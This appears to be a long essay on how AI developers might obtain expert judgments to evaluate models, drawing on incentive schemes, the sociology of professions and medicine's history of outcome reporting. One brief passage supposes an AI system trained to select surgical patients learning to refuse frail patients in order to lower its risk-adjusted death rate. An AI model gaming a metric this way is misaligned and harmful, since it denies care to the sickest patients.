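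Developers can also collect criteria once and reuse them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviewed experts, wrote down how they reasoned and built judging models around those standards. In judging the quality of news sources, these models did better on every measure than leading models without the standards, though Forum AI was evaluating its own method. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' ratings on 110 medical cases to calibrate a judging model, which then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. If calibration on this scale is enough, a developer could proceed even if most of a profession refused to help.

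### Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the truth

Economists have designed payments that reward honest answers even when the buyer can't check them. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the buyer pays each expert according to how well her answer predicts another expert's.

Suppose half of a set of liability clauses are unsound, and a lawyer who reads one carefully reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Two lawyers read the same clause separately. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The developer knows these rates but not which clauses are unsound. If a lawyer says "unsound", the developer treats this as a forecast that her colleague will say the same with a probability of 68%. If $p$ is the probability that her forecast gave to what the colleague actually said,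 she receives, in dollars,

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

A correct forecast therefore pays $0.90 and a wrong one $0.54. If her colleague is honest, she earns $0.78 on average by being honest and $0.65 by reversing her verdicts, even though nobody needs to know the truth to pay her.

But if both lawyers approve every clause without reading it, they always agree and earn $0.90. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013. In a simple version, the developer pays $1 when two lawyers agree on the same clause and deducts $1 when their verdicts on two different clauses match. Lawyers who approve everything then earn nothing. The table also includes a plan in which both lawyers reject every clause that isn't in the traditional wording. Its figures are for a case where half the clauses use the traditional wording and the wording is unrelated to whether a clause is sound.

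| What the lawyers do | Peer prediction | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | $0.78 | $0.18 |
| One reverses her verdicts while the other is honest (her pay) | $0.65 | −$0.18 |
| Both approve everything | $0.90 | $0 |
| Both reject anything untraditional | $0.90 | $0.50 |

The last plan defeats both versions, because lawyers can see the wording more reliably than they can judge the clause. They can coordinate without meeting if a professional body publishes guidance that favours the traditional form. The payments also discourage any lawyer from abandoning the plan. When everybody else follows the wording, a lawyer who does the same earns $0.50 under the deduction scheme, and one who reports honestly earns nothing.

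The Bayesian truth serum, published by Drazen Prelec in 2004, asks each expert to give a verdict and predict how colleagues will answer. It rewards verdicts that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of lawyers call a clause unsound but the typical prediction was 25%, each lawyer who calls it unsound scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)=0.47$, and each who calls it sound scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)=-0.22$. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Lawyers who see the fault expect more colleagues to see it than other lawyers do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate how many see it.

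The Bayesian truth serum can reward a knowledgeable minority, but it doesn't work against a united profession. If all the lawyers say "sound" and predict that everyone will, they each score zero. When the scores for the answer and the prediction carry equal weight, the group's scores always add up to zero, so the profession as a whole loses nothing by coordinating.

A little ground truth can remove the advantage of a pact to approve everything. Suppose the developer knows the right verdict on a tenth of the clauses, mixes them unmarked among the rest, and fines lawyers for each mistake on them. Approving everything is wrong on half of these known clauses and honest reading is wrong on a fifth, so the pact costs an extra 0.03 times the fine per clause, averaged over all clauses. Under peer prediction the pact gains about $0.12 per clause, so a fine of $4 is enough to make honesty pay better.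 The fine would have to be larger for lawyers who expect AI to take their work, and the developer would still have to find someone trustworthy to judge the first tenth.

### When models outscore the experts

Some developers may feel less need for experts' judgments once models outscore experts. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test built from conversations between clinicians and AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

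OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews a test that OpenAI built and graded with its own GPT-5.4. For each of the 525 tasks, one physician writes the conversation and the rubric, and other physicians review and settle them, so at least three physicians are involved. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for unsafe advice, and long answers lose points. The physicians who wrote the competing answers had relevant specialties and couldn't use AI.

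The lead varied widely by task. On writing and documentation, the clinicians' version of GPT-5.4 scored 64.1 and physicians scored 32.1. On questions about patients' care, the scores were 51.0 and 42.7. OpenMFM reports no statistically significant difference on difficult cases from ordinary use. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 34.6 on writing, so almost all of the lead there came from how OpenAI had set up the product. Search tools may have helped, and the product's style may have been closer to what the rubrics reward.

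Physicians still defined success in this test. A physician can notice that someone else's answer lacks a warning that she also left out of her own, and a rubric reviewed by several physicians contains more criteria than one physician would write in an afternoon. In the Chinese study by Zheng and colleagues, physicians' answers met only about a third of the criteria that other physicians had written. Expert ground truth can therefore mean a standard that a group of experts would accept after review, even if few of them meet it. Under that definition, physicians' criteria can still be used to judge a model that outscores every physician.

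The definition stops working well near the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of the points in a rubric reward outdated advice. A model that follows the newer evidence can score at most 95%, while one that repeats the outdated advice can score 100%. This hardly matters for a model that scores 59%, because most of the lost points probably reflect the model's errors. But if a model scores 95%, every lost point could be due to the physicians' mistakes, and the rubric can't show whether it is.

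Asking the physicians to look again may not settle it. In OpenAI's original 2025 HealthBench study, physicians could improve on answers from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. Bokov and colleagues point out that when two medical experts disagree, it isn't always possible to establish which was right. Sometimes the patient's later outcome will show who was right, if the hospital releases the record.

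## How professions win and lose the right to judge their own work

Surgeons have the final say on whether a colleague operated well only because governments, hospitals and patients let them. Sociologists who study how occupations gain and lose this right disagree about whether a profession benefits from keeping its criteria private.

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist who studied doctors, defined a profession partly by its control over how its work is evaluated. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) quotes his view that a profession determines what its work is and "how it shall be performed and evaluated". Skill alone doesn't bring this control. An engineer may know more about bridges than anyone else in her company, but her employer can still decide whether her design is good enough.

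States differ in how much control they grant professions. *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article that describes the situation in the 1960s, reports that American medical associations largely decided how legal power over medicine was used. British doctors had to negotiate with the state through the boards of the health service, and Soviet doctors had no independent body to negotiate for them. A profession whose members are licensed doesn't necessarily have the right to judge its own work. *Do Professions Remain Analytically Distinct From Non‐Professional Occupations* (2026) cites research by Adams on professional bodies in Canada. Their powers varied widely, but at a minimum they controlled who could enter the profession or use its title.

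### Work, and the fights over it

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). A lawyer reading a supplier's liability clause makes a diagnosis when she identifies a cap with no exception for fraud. Her inference is working out whether the law already supplies an exception and whether the other side would accept a change, and her treatment is redrafting the clause. Inference matters most when the diagnosis doesn't determine the treatment. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control* gives the example of an engineer who can't repair a broken bridge with the blueprint from her last repair and has to make new calculations.

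Abstract knowledge connects these steps and lets a profession take on new problems. Carrigan's *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession* quotes a passage in which Abbott lists alcoholism and obesity among the problems that medicine had recently seized. Railway dispatchers did work close to what is now called operations research, but their knowledge never extended beyond railways, and their occupation declined as the railways did. Whoever defines a problem also has a strong claim to judge when it is solved. For example, defining heavy drinking as a disease rather than a sin gives doctors, instead of priests, the claim to judge whether a drinker has recovered.

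Occupations claim control over work in the workplace, before the public and in law. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) uses Abbott's theory to review 124 publications about nurses seeking to prescribe medicines, a task doctors had traditionally controlled. Seven countries had let nurses prescribe, and two more were preparing to. A hospital short of doctors might already have relied on nurses' advice about medicines, but nurses could not sign prescriptions until the law changed. Abbott argues that professions in the United States win legal protection through public opinion.

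Few of these contests end with one profession in full control. The examples in the table come from Kroezen and colleagues and from Sako and colleagues. The last column is an inference, because Abbott's categories describe who controls the work and don't always show who evaluates it.

| Settlement | Example | Who would probably judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Only doctors prescribe | Doctors |
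| Subordination | Paralegals work under lawyers | Lawyers |
| Intellectual control | Nurses supply medicines under a protocol that doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote together | The team that wrote the protocol |
| Division of labour | Accountants and lawyers share tax work | Each profession, for its own part |
| Advisory control | Clergy advise on cases that doctors or psychiatrists treat | Doctors or psychiatrists |
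| Division by client | Physicians once treated the upper class, surgeons the middle class and apothecaries the lower classes | Each group, for its own clients |

Kroezen and colleagues count both doctors and nurses as having full control over prescribing where nurses can independently prescribe a wide range of medicines. Abbott thought it very rare for two professions to both have full control. In such places, a developer could ask nurses to grade an AI system's prescriptions if doctors refused. Nurses' prescribing rights seemed to go further in countries that had introduced them to improve efficiency. A government that wants cheaper care may therefore create a second group of competent evaluators without intending to.

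Sako and colleagues tested a related idea on online job advertisements from 2014 to 2020. They expected lawyers who closely protect their control over legal work to keep new digital tasks for themselves or their paralegals, and other lawyers to share those tasks with specialists such as data scientists. The advertisements fitted this pattern in comparisons of the United States with Britain, where the profession is less protective, and of traditional British law firms with newer kinds of firm. But job advertisements show whom firms wanted to hire, which may not be the people who checked the work.

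### How much to write down

In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson describes professions as groups that organise a market and then close it. Givati and Berlinsky (2021), in *The ‘disenchantment’ of traditional acupuncturists in higher education*, quote her account of how professions turn scarce knowledge and skills into "social and economic reward". Doctors standardised their training and services, eliminated competitors and won state support for their control of medical education. Writing knowledge down helped because schools could then train practitioners to work in similar ways, and the public could tell them apart from everyone else.

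In a 1970 study of French university hospitals, the sociologists Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille pointed out that a profession can weaken its control over its work by writing too much of it down. They described professional work as a mixture of indeterminate judgment ($I$), which rests on experience and personal qualities, and codified technique ($T$), which outsiders can learn and check. The higher the ratio $I/T$, the harder it is for outsiders to judge the work. If rules settle eight of the ten decisions in a contract review, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25, and a rule that settles one more lowers it to 1/9, or about 0.11. Real decisions aren't equal units, so the ratio is better for rough comparisons than for measurement.

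Abbott thinks a profession is at risk when the link between its diagnoses and treatments is either too fixed or too obscure. Carrigan, in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, quotes his warning that tying each diagnosis too firmly to a treatment "may lead to demands for delegation, or deprofessionalisation". If lawyers published a rule for every liability clause, companies could have their purchasing staff apply the rules and stop paying lawyers. But if lawyers rejected drafts without ever explaining why, clients might suspect them of doing it for the fees. Carrigan points out that obscure language undermines the legitimacy of a profession that can't clearly show its work is effective.

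British acupuncturists ran into both dangers. From the mid-1990s, they set up university degrees to gain the standing of other health professions. Many of them saw their skill as a craft that is hard to codify, which could look like vagueness to universities and the public. Putting it into a syllabus made it easier for critics to examine. Givati and Berlinsky interviewed ten acupuncture teachers and found that the move into universities had left them academically marginal and more exposed to scrutiny. Codification itself may not have done the damage, because acupuncture's theories conflict with those of scientific medicine, and a practice with better evidence might have gained from the same exposure.

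Doctors have much better evidence for their treatments, and they too have lost some independence as their knowledge has been codified. *Clinical judgement and the medical profession* argues that treating medicine as the application of outside science reduces the doctor's role to checking whether a patient matches the relevant study. This view, together with tight budgets and fear of lawsuits, has led to extensive regulation by outsiders.

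It is easier to tell afterwards than in advance whether a profession has codified too much or too little of its work. If the profession loses work, a supporter of Abbott's theory can choose whichever explanation fits. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, object that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. A fair test would measure how much of their work several professions had codified, before anyone knew which of them would lose work.

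If Abbott is right, though, complete secrecy is a poor strategy for a profession. It has reason to publish enough criteria to be believed and leave the rest to its members' judgment. Lawyers might publish the rule that a liability cap needs a fraud exception, but not how low a cap they would accept. A developer would then have a rubric that looks complete but covers only the easier decisions. Some of this withholding may be unavoidable, since Champy argues in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work* that certain work involves uncertainty that nobody can remove.

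### Licensing as protection for clients

Economists have a more favourable explanation of professional control. In a 1963 article on medical care, Kenneth Arrow argued that patients have to rely on trust because they can't try out an operation before buying it and usually know far less than the doctor about what it can achieve. He saw licensing and professional ethics partly as ways to make that trust reasonable. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave the name "credence" to qualities that a buyer can't easily judge even after the purchase. For example, a patient who feels well after an operation may never find out whether she needed it.

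Suppose clients value a sound contract review at $1,000 and a careless one at $200, and can't tell them apart. If half of all reviews are sound, clients will pay up to $600 for a review. If a sound review costs a lawyer $700 to produce, careful lawyers leave the market, and clients can buy only careless reviews. A licensing exam that excludes careless lawyers makes sound reviews available again, and each one is worth $300 more to the client than it costs the lawyer.

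The fee determines how lawyers and clients divide that $300. Clients get all of it at $700, but if the profession also limits the number of licences until the fee reaches $1,000, it all goes to lawyers. So the same licence can protect clients and enrich lawyers, and high fees alone don't show which purpose it mainly serves. Hayne Leland modelled this problem in 1979 and found that minimum standards can help clients in such markets, but that a profession that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high.

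Supporters of self-regulation often describe it as an exchange. In the "regulative bargain" that Bell and Rogers (2025) explain in *Becoming, Doing, Being*, lawyers accept high standards of competence and ethics in return for a protected field of work and the right to discipline their own members. The state benefits too if lawyers can recognise bad legal work that an official would miss.

Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a profession's control protects clients or serves its own interests. If licensing protects clients, the quality of work should improve more in states that tighten their rules than in similar states that don't. The people who measure quality shouldn't know who did the work. Excluding rivals is also harder to justify if they do equally well. For example, if similar patients recover equally well whether a nurse or a doctor prescribes, patient safety is a weak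 reason to stop nurses from prescribing. These tests are easiest to apply where outcomes can be measured. If expert judgment is the only measure, the evidence may have to come from the profession whose motives are in question.

How a profession treats its bad practitioners is also evidence of whether it protects clients or itself. A licence is meant to assure clients that its holder is competent, so a profession that wanted to protect them would have reason to warn them about holders who aren't. Keeping bad practice secret doesn't prove self-interest, because practitioners may admit mistakes more readily in private. But a profession that defends secrecy on those grounds should be able to show that the mistakes become rarer.

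### The contest over personal problems

One case study in Abbott's book concerns the isolation and unhappiness many people felt as industrialisation broke up older communities. As the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises it, clergy, neurologists, psychiatrists and psychotherapists competed for about a century to diagnose and treat these "personal problems". Psychologists later played a large part in testing the treatments. The contest changed both who provided treatment and who could credibly say that it had worked.

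The clergy first judged their work by a standard that outsiders couldn't check. According to *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (Abbott, 1980), early pastoral theory treated everyday troubles as aids to salvation. A minister could therefore succeed with a grieving widow who remained sad, if her grief brought her closer to God. The church could judge whether it had by its own teaching, and no later event in her life could prove that judgment wrong.

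Neurologists offered physical explanations. Their best-known diagnosis was neurasthenia, a supposed exhaustion of the nerves, which Silas Weir Mitchell treated with weeks of bed rest and heavy feeding. A patient could say whether she felt better, but the neurologist decided whether her nerves had recovered, and no test could show he was wrong. Charlotte Perkins Gilman, one of Mitchell's patients, believed the cure had nearly destroyed her mind. She had no standing to dispute the treatment on medical grounds, so she took her case to the public in a short story, "The Yellow Wallpaper" (1892).

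Psychiatrists worked in state asylums before they took on personal problems, and the asylums published their results. Superintendents counted their own patients' recoveries and reported very high rates. In the 1870s Pliny Earle, himself a superintendent, showed that they had been counting recoveries instead of people, so a patient who relapsed and recovered several times counted as several successes. He could discover this because he had access to the records and understood them. An outsider who saw only the published rates would have had little reason to suspect them.

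Some clergy tried to win the work back. In 1906 Elwood Worcester and Samuel McComb, ministers at Emmanuel Church in Boston, began treating nervous complaints with help from doctors, including Isador Coriat. Doctors examined applicants first, so the ministers depended on a medical diagnosis even in their own church. *Mental Healing and the Emmanuel Movement Religion and Medicine*, a 1908 journal review, discussed the movement both as a cure and as propaganda for the Church. Later pastoral theories claimed to treat everyday problems directly, but Abbott found that they had taken their ideas from psychiatry.

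Abbott therefore rejects the common story that psychiatrists simply inherited these problems from the clergy. Other professionals were already handling many of them in the nineteenth century, and there were very few psychiatrists until after the Second World War. Gerald Gurin and colleagues found in 1960 that Americans in distress still turned most often to clergy (42%), then to doctors (30%) and mental-health specialists (28%). Psychiatry had supplied much of the theory while clergy still saw many of the people, so a profession can lose control of the criteria for judging its work long before it loses the work itself.

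Psychotherapists built a profession on Sigmund Freud's theories, with its own institutions and a growing number of clients. If a patient complained that psychoanalysis wasn't working, the analyst could interpret the complaint as resistance to the treatment, which made it weak evidence against the analyst. *The Challenge of Results in Psychotherapy*, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, acknowledged psychiatrists' "continued neglect of the results of psychotherapy".

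The psychologist Hans Eysenck made this neglect hard to ignore in 1952, when he argued that about two-thirds of neurotic patients recovered or improved considerably within two years, with or without psychotherapy. If that was right, a therapist who saw two-thirds of her patients improve had no evidence that she had helped them. Researchers needed to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones.

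In later trials described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, researchers randomly assigned people on a waiting list to therapy or no therapy, and the assessors didn't know who had received it. Untreated people often improved, as Eysenck had said, but treated people were more likely to improve and did so faster. The therapists were right that their work helped, but it took a test outside their control to show it. The researchers could test the treatment without using the therapists' criteria because they didn't need to know how a good therapist decides what to say. They still had to choose what to measure, and an analyst who aimed at self-understanding could object to a questionnaire about symptoms.

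The trials gave insurers a reason to intervene. *What Qualifies as Evidence* describes a proposal that insurers use trial results to justify limiting or refusing cover, even against the practitioner's judgment of a particular patient. By the 2000s some analysts had accepted that they needed such results. Psychotherapy Networker's *Defining Psychotherapy* reports that the analyst Owen Renik argued his profession could stop its decline only by proving that it measurably relieved symptoms. New psychiatric drugs had also contributed to that decline by giving patients and insurers an alternative.

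The clergy largely escaped outside judgment. After Kenneth Nally killed himself while receiving counselling from his church in California, his parents sued the pastoral counsellors for negligence. Griffith and Young, who reviewed the case, expected such suits to create more work for forensic psychiatrists. Psychiatrists would then have testified about the competence of a profession they had long competed with. The California Supreme Court ruled for the church in 1988. According to Church Law & Tax's *Court Could Resolve Malpractice Suit Against Deacon*, most American courts have rejected claims of clergy malpractice, although a few have allowed them when the counselling wasn't religious.

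Therapists lost much of their right to judge their own results once researchers had a measure that didn't depend on them and insurers had a financial reason to use it. But a trial measures an average effect, so it can't establish whether therapy helped a particular patient who might have recovered anyway. An insurer may be a less trustworthy judge of such a case than the therapist, because it saves money whenever it concludes that treatment isn't working.

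## Medical outcome records, peer review and the right to judge care

Outsiders should find it easier to judge surgeons' results than therapists', because nobody disputes whether a patient died. In the early twentieth century Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, wanted every hospital to record such results. Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, describes the card Codman designed for each patient, which listed the symptoms, the diagnosis behind the treatment, the treatment plan, any complications, the diagnosis at discharge and the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would review disappointing cases and ask what had gone wrong.

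Answering that question still took medical judgment. Codman's list of possible causes included a surgeon's lack of skill, poor equipment, a patient who couldn't cooperate and a disease nobody could have cured. A death shows that the treatment failed, but not which of these caused the failure. Codman assigned causes to his own failures, including all 141 deaths among his patients in 15 years at the hospital. An outsider with Codman's cards could have counted the deaths, but would have needed another surgeon to check Codman's explanations.

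Codman's colleagues did not welcome the comparison. In 1914 he resigned in protest against promotion by seniority, then applied to become surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results over ten years had been better than those of other surgeons. The next year, while chairing a medical meeting, he unveiled a cartoon of Boston's wealthy residents as an ostrich kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors. He lost friends, income, his Harvard teaching post and the chair of the local medical society. Some of this was probably a reaction to the insult. Codman wrote that Massachusetts General went on to keep end-result cards, so his colleagues may have objected more to the public comparison of results than to recording them.

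The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, put Codman in charge of its committee on hospital standards. *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that when the College began inspecting hospitals in 1918, only 89 of 692 met its minimum standard. That is 12.9%, although Jacobs gives it as about 14%. In 1919 the College reported the total to its members and burned the list of hospitals to keep it from the press. *Century Old QI Lessons* (Society of Hospital Medicine, 2014) places the burning in the basement of a New York City hotel.

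The inspectors had checked for such things as an organised medical staff, written records and a laboratory, but hadn't measured whether patients recovered. The College published these criteria, which its regents formally adopted as a one-page document on December 20, 1919, according to the American College of Surgeons. But it destroyed the list of hospitals that had failed, so nobody can now recover it, whereas a court can order a hospital to hand over a secret file.

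In 1951 the College and other medical and hospital associations founded the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, which took over the inspections. When the Commission tried to evaluate clinical care as well as buildings and records, the American Medical Association (AMA) blocked it, insisting that only physicians could judge such care. In 1965 Congress made hospitals approved by the Commission eligible for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, even though doctors had helped to restrict what the inspections covered.

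### How New York published surgeons' death rates

Much more outcome data became public in New York State. The state's health department collected data on coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. In December 1990 it published hospitals' death rates for the previous year, but not those of individual surgeons. The newspaper *Newsday* sued for the surgeons' figures under the state's freedom of information law, won, and printed them in December 1991.

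Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, explain that the department had resisted because most surgeons did too few operations in a year for a reliable rate. The objection was sound. If a surgeon operates on 50 patients who each have a 2% risk of death, she has about an 8% chance of losing three or more, a death rate of at least 6%.

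Doctors were so angry that the department's own cardiac advisory committee voted to recommend that hospitals stop identifying surgeons in the data they submitted. No one could then have obtained the surgeons' figures through a later lawsuit. In 1992 the two sides agreed to publish three-year rates and to name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital. Chance still has a large effect on these rates. A surgeon with 200 patients, each with a 2% risk of death, will usually lose between one and eight of them, so her published rate could be from 0.5% to 4%.

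Surgeons also differ in how sick their patients are. The department therefore estimates each patient's risk of death from age, other illnesses and similar facts, and averages these estimates to get the surgeon's expected death rate. It then calculates

$$\text{risk-adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{expected rate}} \times \text{statewide rate}$$

If 3% of a surgeon's patients die, the model predicted 4%, and the statewide rate is 2%, her risk-adjusted rate is 1.5%. That is better than the statewide average, even though her patients died at a higher rate. According to *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, the reports for 2014 to 2016 counted any death within 30 days or during the same hospital stay, whichever was longer, so a hospital can't improve its figures by sending a dying patient home.

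Hospitals report the risk factors themselves, so they could exaggerate how ill their patients are. Chassin and colleagues compared samples of the data with medical records and found no significant difference in the expected death rates. But an audit of operations doesn't include patients whom surgeons turned away.

Turning patients away can improve a surgeon's rate, because the model leaves out some of what she knows about them. Suppose it assigns each of 100 patients a 4% risk, but the surgeon can see that 20 are frail and have a 10% risk, while the other 80 have a 2.5% risk. If she operates on all 100, her expected rate is 4%, as predicted. If she refuses the frail patients, her expected rate is 2.5% against a prediction of 4%, and her risk-adjusted rate falls from 2% to 1.25% although her skill hasn't changed.

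### Whether surgeons avoided sick patients

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published death rates for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair. The surgeons' answers may differ from what they do in practice, and some of them had an interest in making the reports look harmful.

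In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare patients' outcomes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had similar reports, with those in other states. Because surgeons can choose their bypass patients but not who has a heart attack, the study also followed everyone over 65 admitted with a heart attack. It measured illness mainly by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year.

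After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier on this measure, relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients did not. More heart-attack patients had bypasses, and all of the increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this sicker group rose significantly under one assumption about when the reports took effect, but not under the other.

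The reports also did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and earlier studies had found large falls in deaths after bypass surgery in New York. But those studies counted only patients who had the operation, so part of the improvement could have come from surgeons turning sicker patients away. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their study included only two states that issued reports, and something else may have changed there at the same time, but the difference between the bypass and heart-attack patients is hard to explain unless surgeons were selecting their patients.

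Officials can reduce the distortion by changing what they count. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons became less cautious in places that excluded patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood after a heart attack. But this also removes the public check on how well surgeons treat those patients. Officials can instead follow everyone with the disease, as Dranove and colleagues did, so that a patient who is refused surgery and dies still counts.

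An AI system trained to select patients for surgery, and rewarded for a low risk-adjusted death rate, would learn to refuse frail patients even if the profession hid nothing. The data also arrive late. In April 2020, New York's latest surgeon-level report covered operations from 2014 to 2016, and an AI developer may replace a model several times during a delay that long.

Other places have released less. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court protects VA cardiac surgery morbidity statistics* (1996) reports that a federal court let the Veterans Administration withhold death rates for hospitals with only one heart-surgery team, because the figures would identify the head surgeon. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* explains that Britain's cardiac surgeons' society first published only whether each surgeon's death rate fell within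 a 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. If the average was 2%, a surgeon doing 200 operations would be expected to lose four patients but would have had to lose 14 or 15 to fall outside the interval. *The Guardian* then used freedom of information law to get death rates for individual surgeons.

Surgeons object mainly to the publication of their individual results. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a questionnaire in which 90% of cardiothoracic surgeons wanted these results collected but not made public.

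### What remains closed, and to whom

Even a perfectly accurate death rate doesn't explain why a patient died. Hospitals investigate that through peer review, where doctors examine a colleague's case and judge whether the care was acceptable. Every American state gives these reviews some legal protection, usually by keeping them out of malpractice suits, but federal courts have often refused to apply it to claims under federal law. In 2004 Florida's voters went further and gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents.

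Patients' charts are easier to obtain. Federal privacy rules let a hospital share them without consent once it has removed 18 kinds of identifying detail, or an expert has found the risk of identification very small. An AI developer can therefore buy thousands of charts of patients who died after surgery, but generally can't get the peer reviews in which the surgeons' colleagues concluded that some of those patients should never have had the operation. A hospital that shared those reviews might lose its legal protection in court.

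The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added national secrecy rules. Hospitals can send analyses of errors and near misses to specialised patient safety organisations, and federal law then bars most courts and outsiders from seeing them. Sending a copy of a patient's chart doesn't make the original secret. The Act allows the release of material that identifies no patient, doctor or hospital. It also lets a hospital hire a contractor to use the protected files for safety work. An AI company could be that contractor, but this wouldn't entitle it to use the files to build a product for sale.

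The best argument for this secrecy is that it leads doctors to report more mistakes. When a surgeon amputated the wrong leg of a patient in 1995, the Joint Commission could find no similar case in the medical literature. Once it began collecting reports of serious accidents, it typically learned of 50 to 75 operations on the wrong part of the body each year. Hospitals' lawyers still feared that the reports would leak and lead to lawsuits, and the Commission had to make reporting voluntary.

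Some of those reports described nurses who had mistaken concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, for a dilute salt solution used to flush intravenous lines. In 1998 the Commission told hospitals to remove the concentrate from nursing units, and within a few years deaths from this mistake had almost disappeared. Confidential evidence led to a public criterion that anyone, including an AI developer, can check. Defenders of secrecy can cite this as a case where a mistake became rarer, although no comparison group shows how many reports the Commission would have received without confidentiality.

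The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990, records malpractice payments and serious disciplinary action against doctors. Hospitals must consult it when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards. The public can download a version without names. In 2011 the government temporarily withdrew that file after a reporter matched entries to a doctor, and it now forbids users to identify anyone. What the register contains also depends on hospitals' decisions. They need not report a restriction on a doctor's practice that lasts 30 days or less, and the advocacy group Public Citizen found in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported one.

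Copyright covers some of the texts doctors use in their work. The American Medical Association owns the codes that doctors in the US use to bill for procedures, and it charges for their use in software even though the government requires them. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network lets people read its treatment guidelines after free registration, but commercial use needs permission. A developer can avoid copying a guideline by restating its rules in different words, but can't do the same with billing codes, because they are useful only if everyone uses the same ones.

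| Material | AI developer | Regulator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient charts | Yes, without identifying details or under a contract | Yes, for official oversight | Its own |
| Peer-review files | Generally no | Depends on the state and the agency | Its own |
| Patient safety analyses | Anonymous material, or as a safety contractor | Only under narrow exceptions | Its own, and anonymous material from others |
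| National Practitioner Data Bank | Anonymous file only | Licensing boards can see names | Yes, and it must check |
| Billing codes and licensed guidelines | Yes, with a licence | Yes, often under an agreement | Yes, with a licence |

A hospital that builds its own AI system is much better placed to test it than an outside company, because it can compare the system's advice with its charts and sometimes with its reviewers' findings. But the hospital then controls the evidence about its own product, and a regulator may be unable to see the files that would show whether it tested the system honestly.

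### Chiropractors, nurses and insurers

If doctors won't judge an AI system's work, a developer could ask another occupation. The AMA spent years trying to exclude one rival, chiropractors, who treat the spine and joints by manipulation. In 1963 it set up a Committee on Quackery to eliminate chiropractic. The AMA's ethical rules also discouraged doctors from referring patients to chiropractors or working with them. Chester Wilk and four other chiropractors sued the AMA in 1976.

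The AMA argued that it was protecting patients from unscientific treatment. An appeals court ruled that this defence could succeed only if the concern was genuine, objectively reasonable and the main motive for the boycott, and if nothing less restrictive would have protected patients. In 1987 Judge Susan Getzendanner accepted that the concern was genuine but found that the AMA hadn't proved all the other conditions. For example, it could have tried a public education campaign instead. She ruled that the boycott had broken antitrust law, and the appeals court upheld her decision in 1990.

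*Wilk v. AMA* limited what a profession may do to its rivals, but Judge Getzendanner declined to decide whether chiropractic was valid. A developer who asked chiropractors to judge treatments for back pain would have evaluators independent of doctors, but those evaluators would have their own theory and income to defend. The ruling wouldn't help the developer decide whom to believe.

Nurse practitioners, who have advanced clinical training, are more promising because researchers have compared their results with doctors'. More than half of American states let them practise without a doctor's supervision. In a trial published in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to primary care from nurse practitioners or doctors, and found the two groups about equally healthy after six months. In a 2022 study of emergency departments in veterans' hospitals, David Chan and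 Yiqun Chen found that nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions than doctors' patients. But when they compared random pairs of one nurse practitioner and one doctor, the nurse practitioner did better in 38% of them.

So a developer shouldn't assume that nurse practitioners can grade every kind of medical work, or that a doctor's licence guarantees a better grader. For routine primary care, though, doctors alone probably can't keep AI developers from finding competent evaluators.

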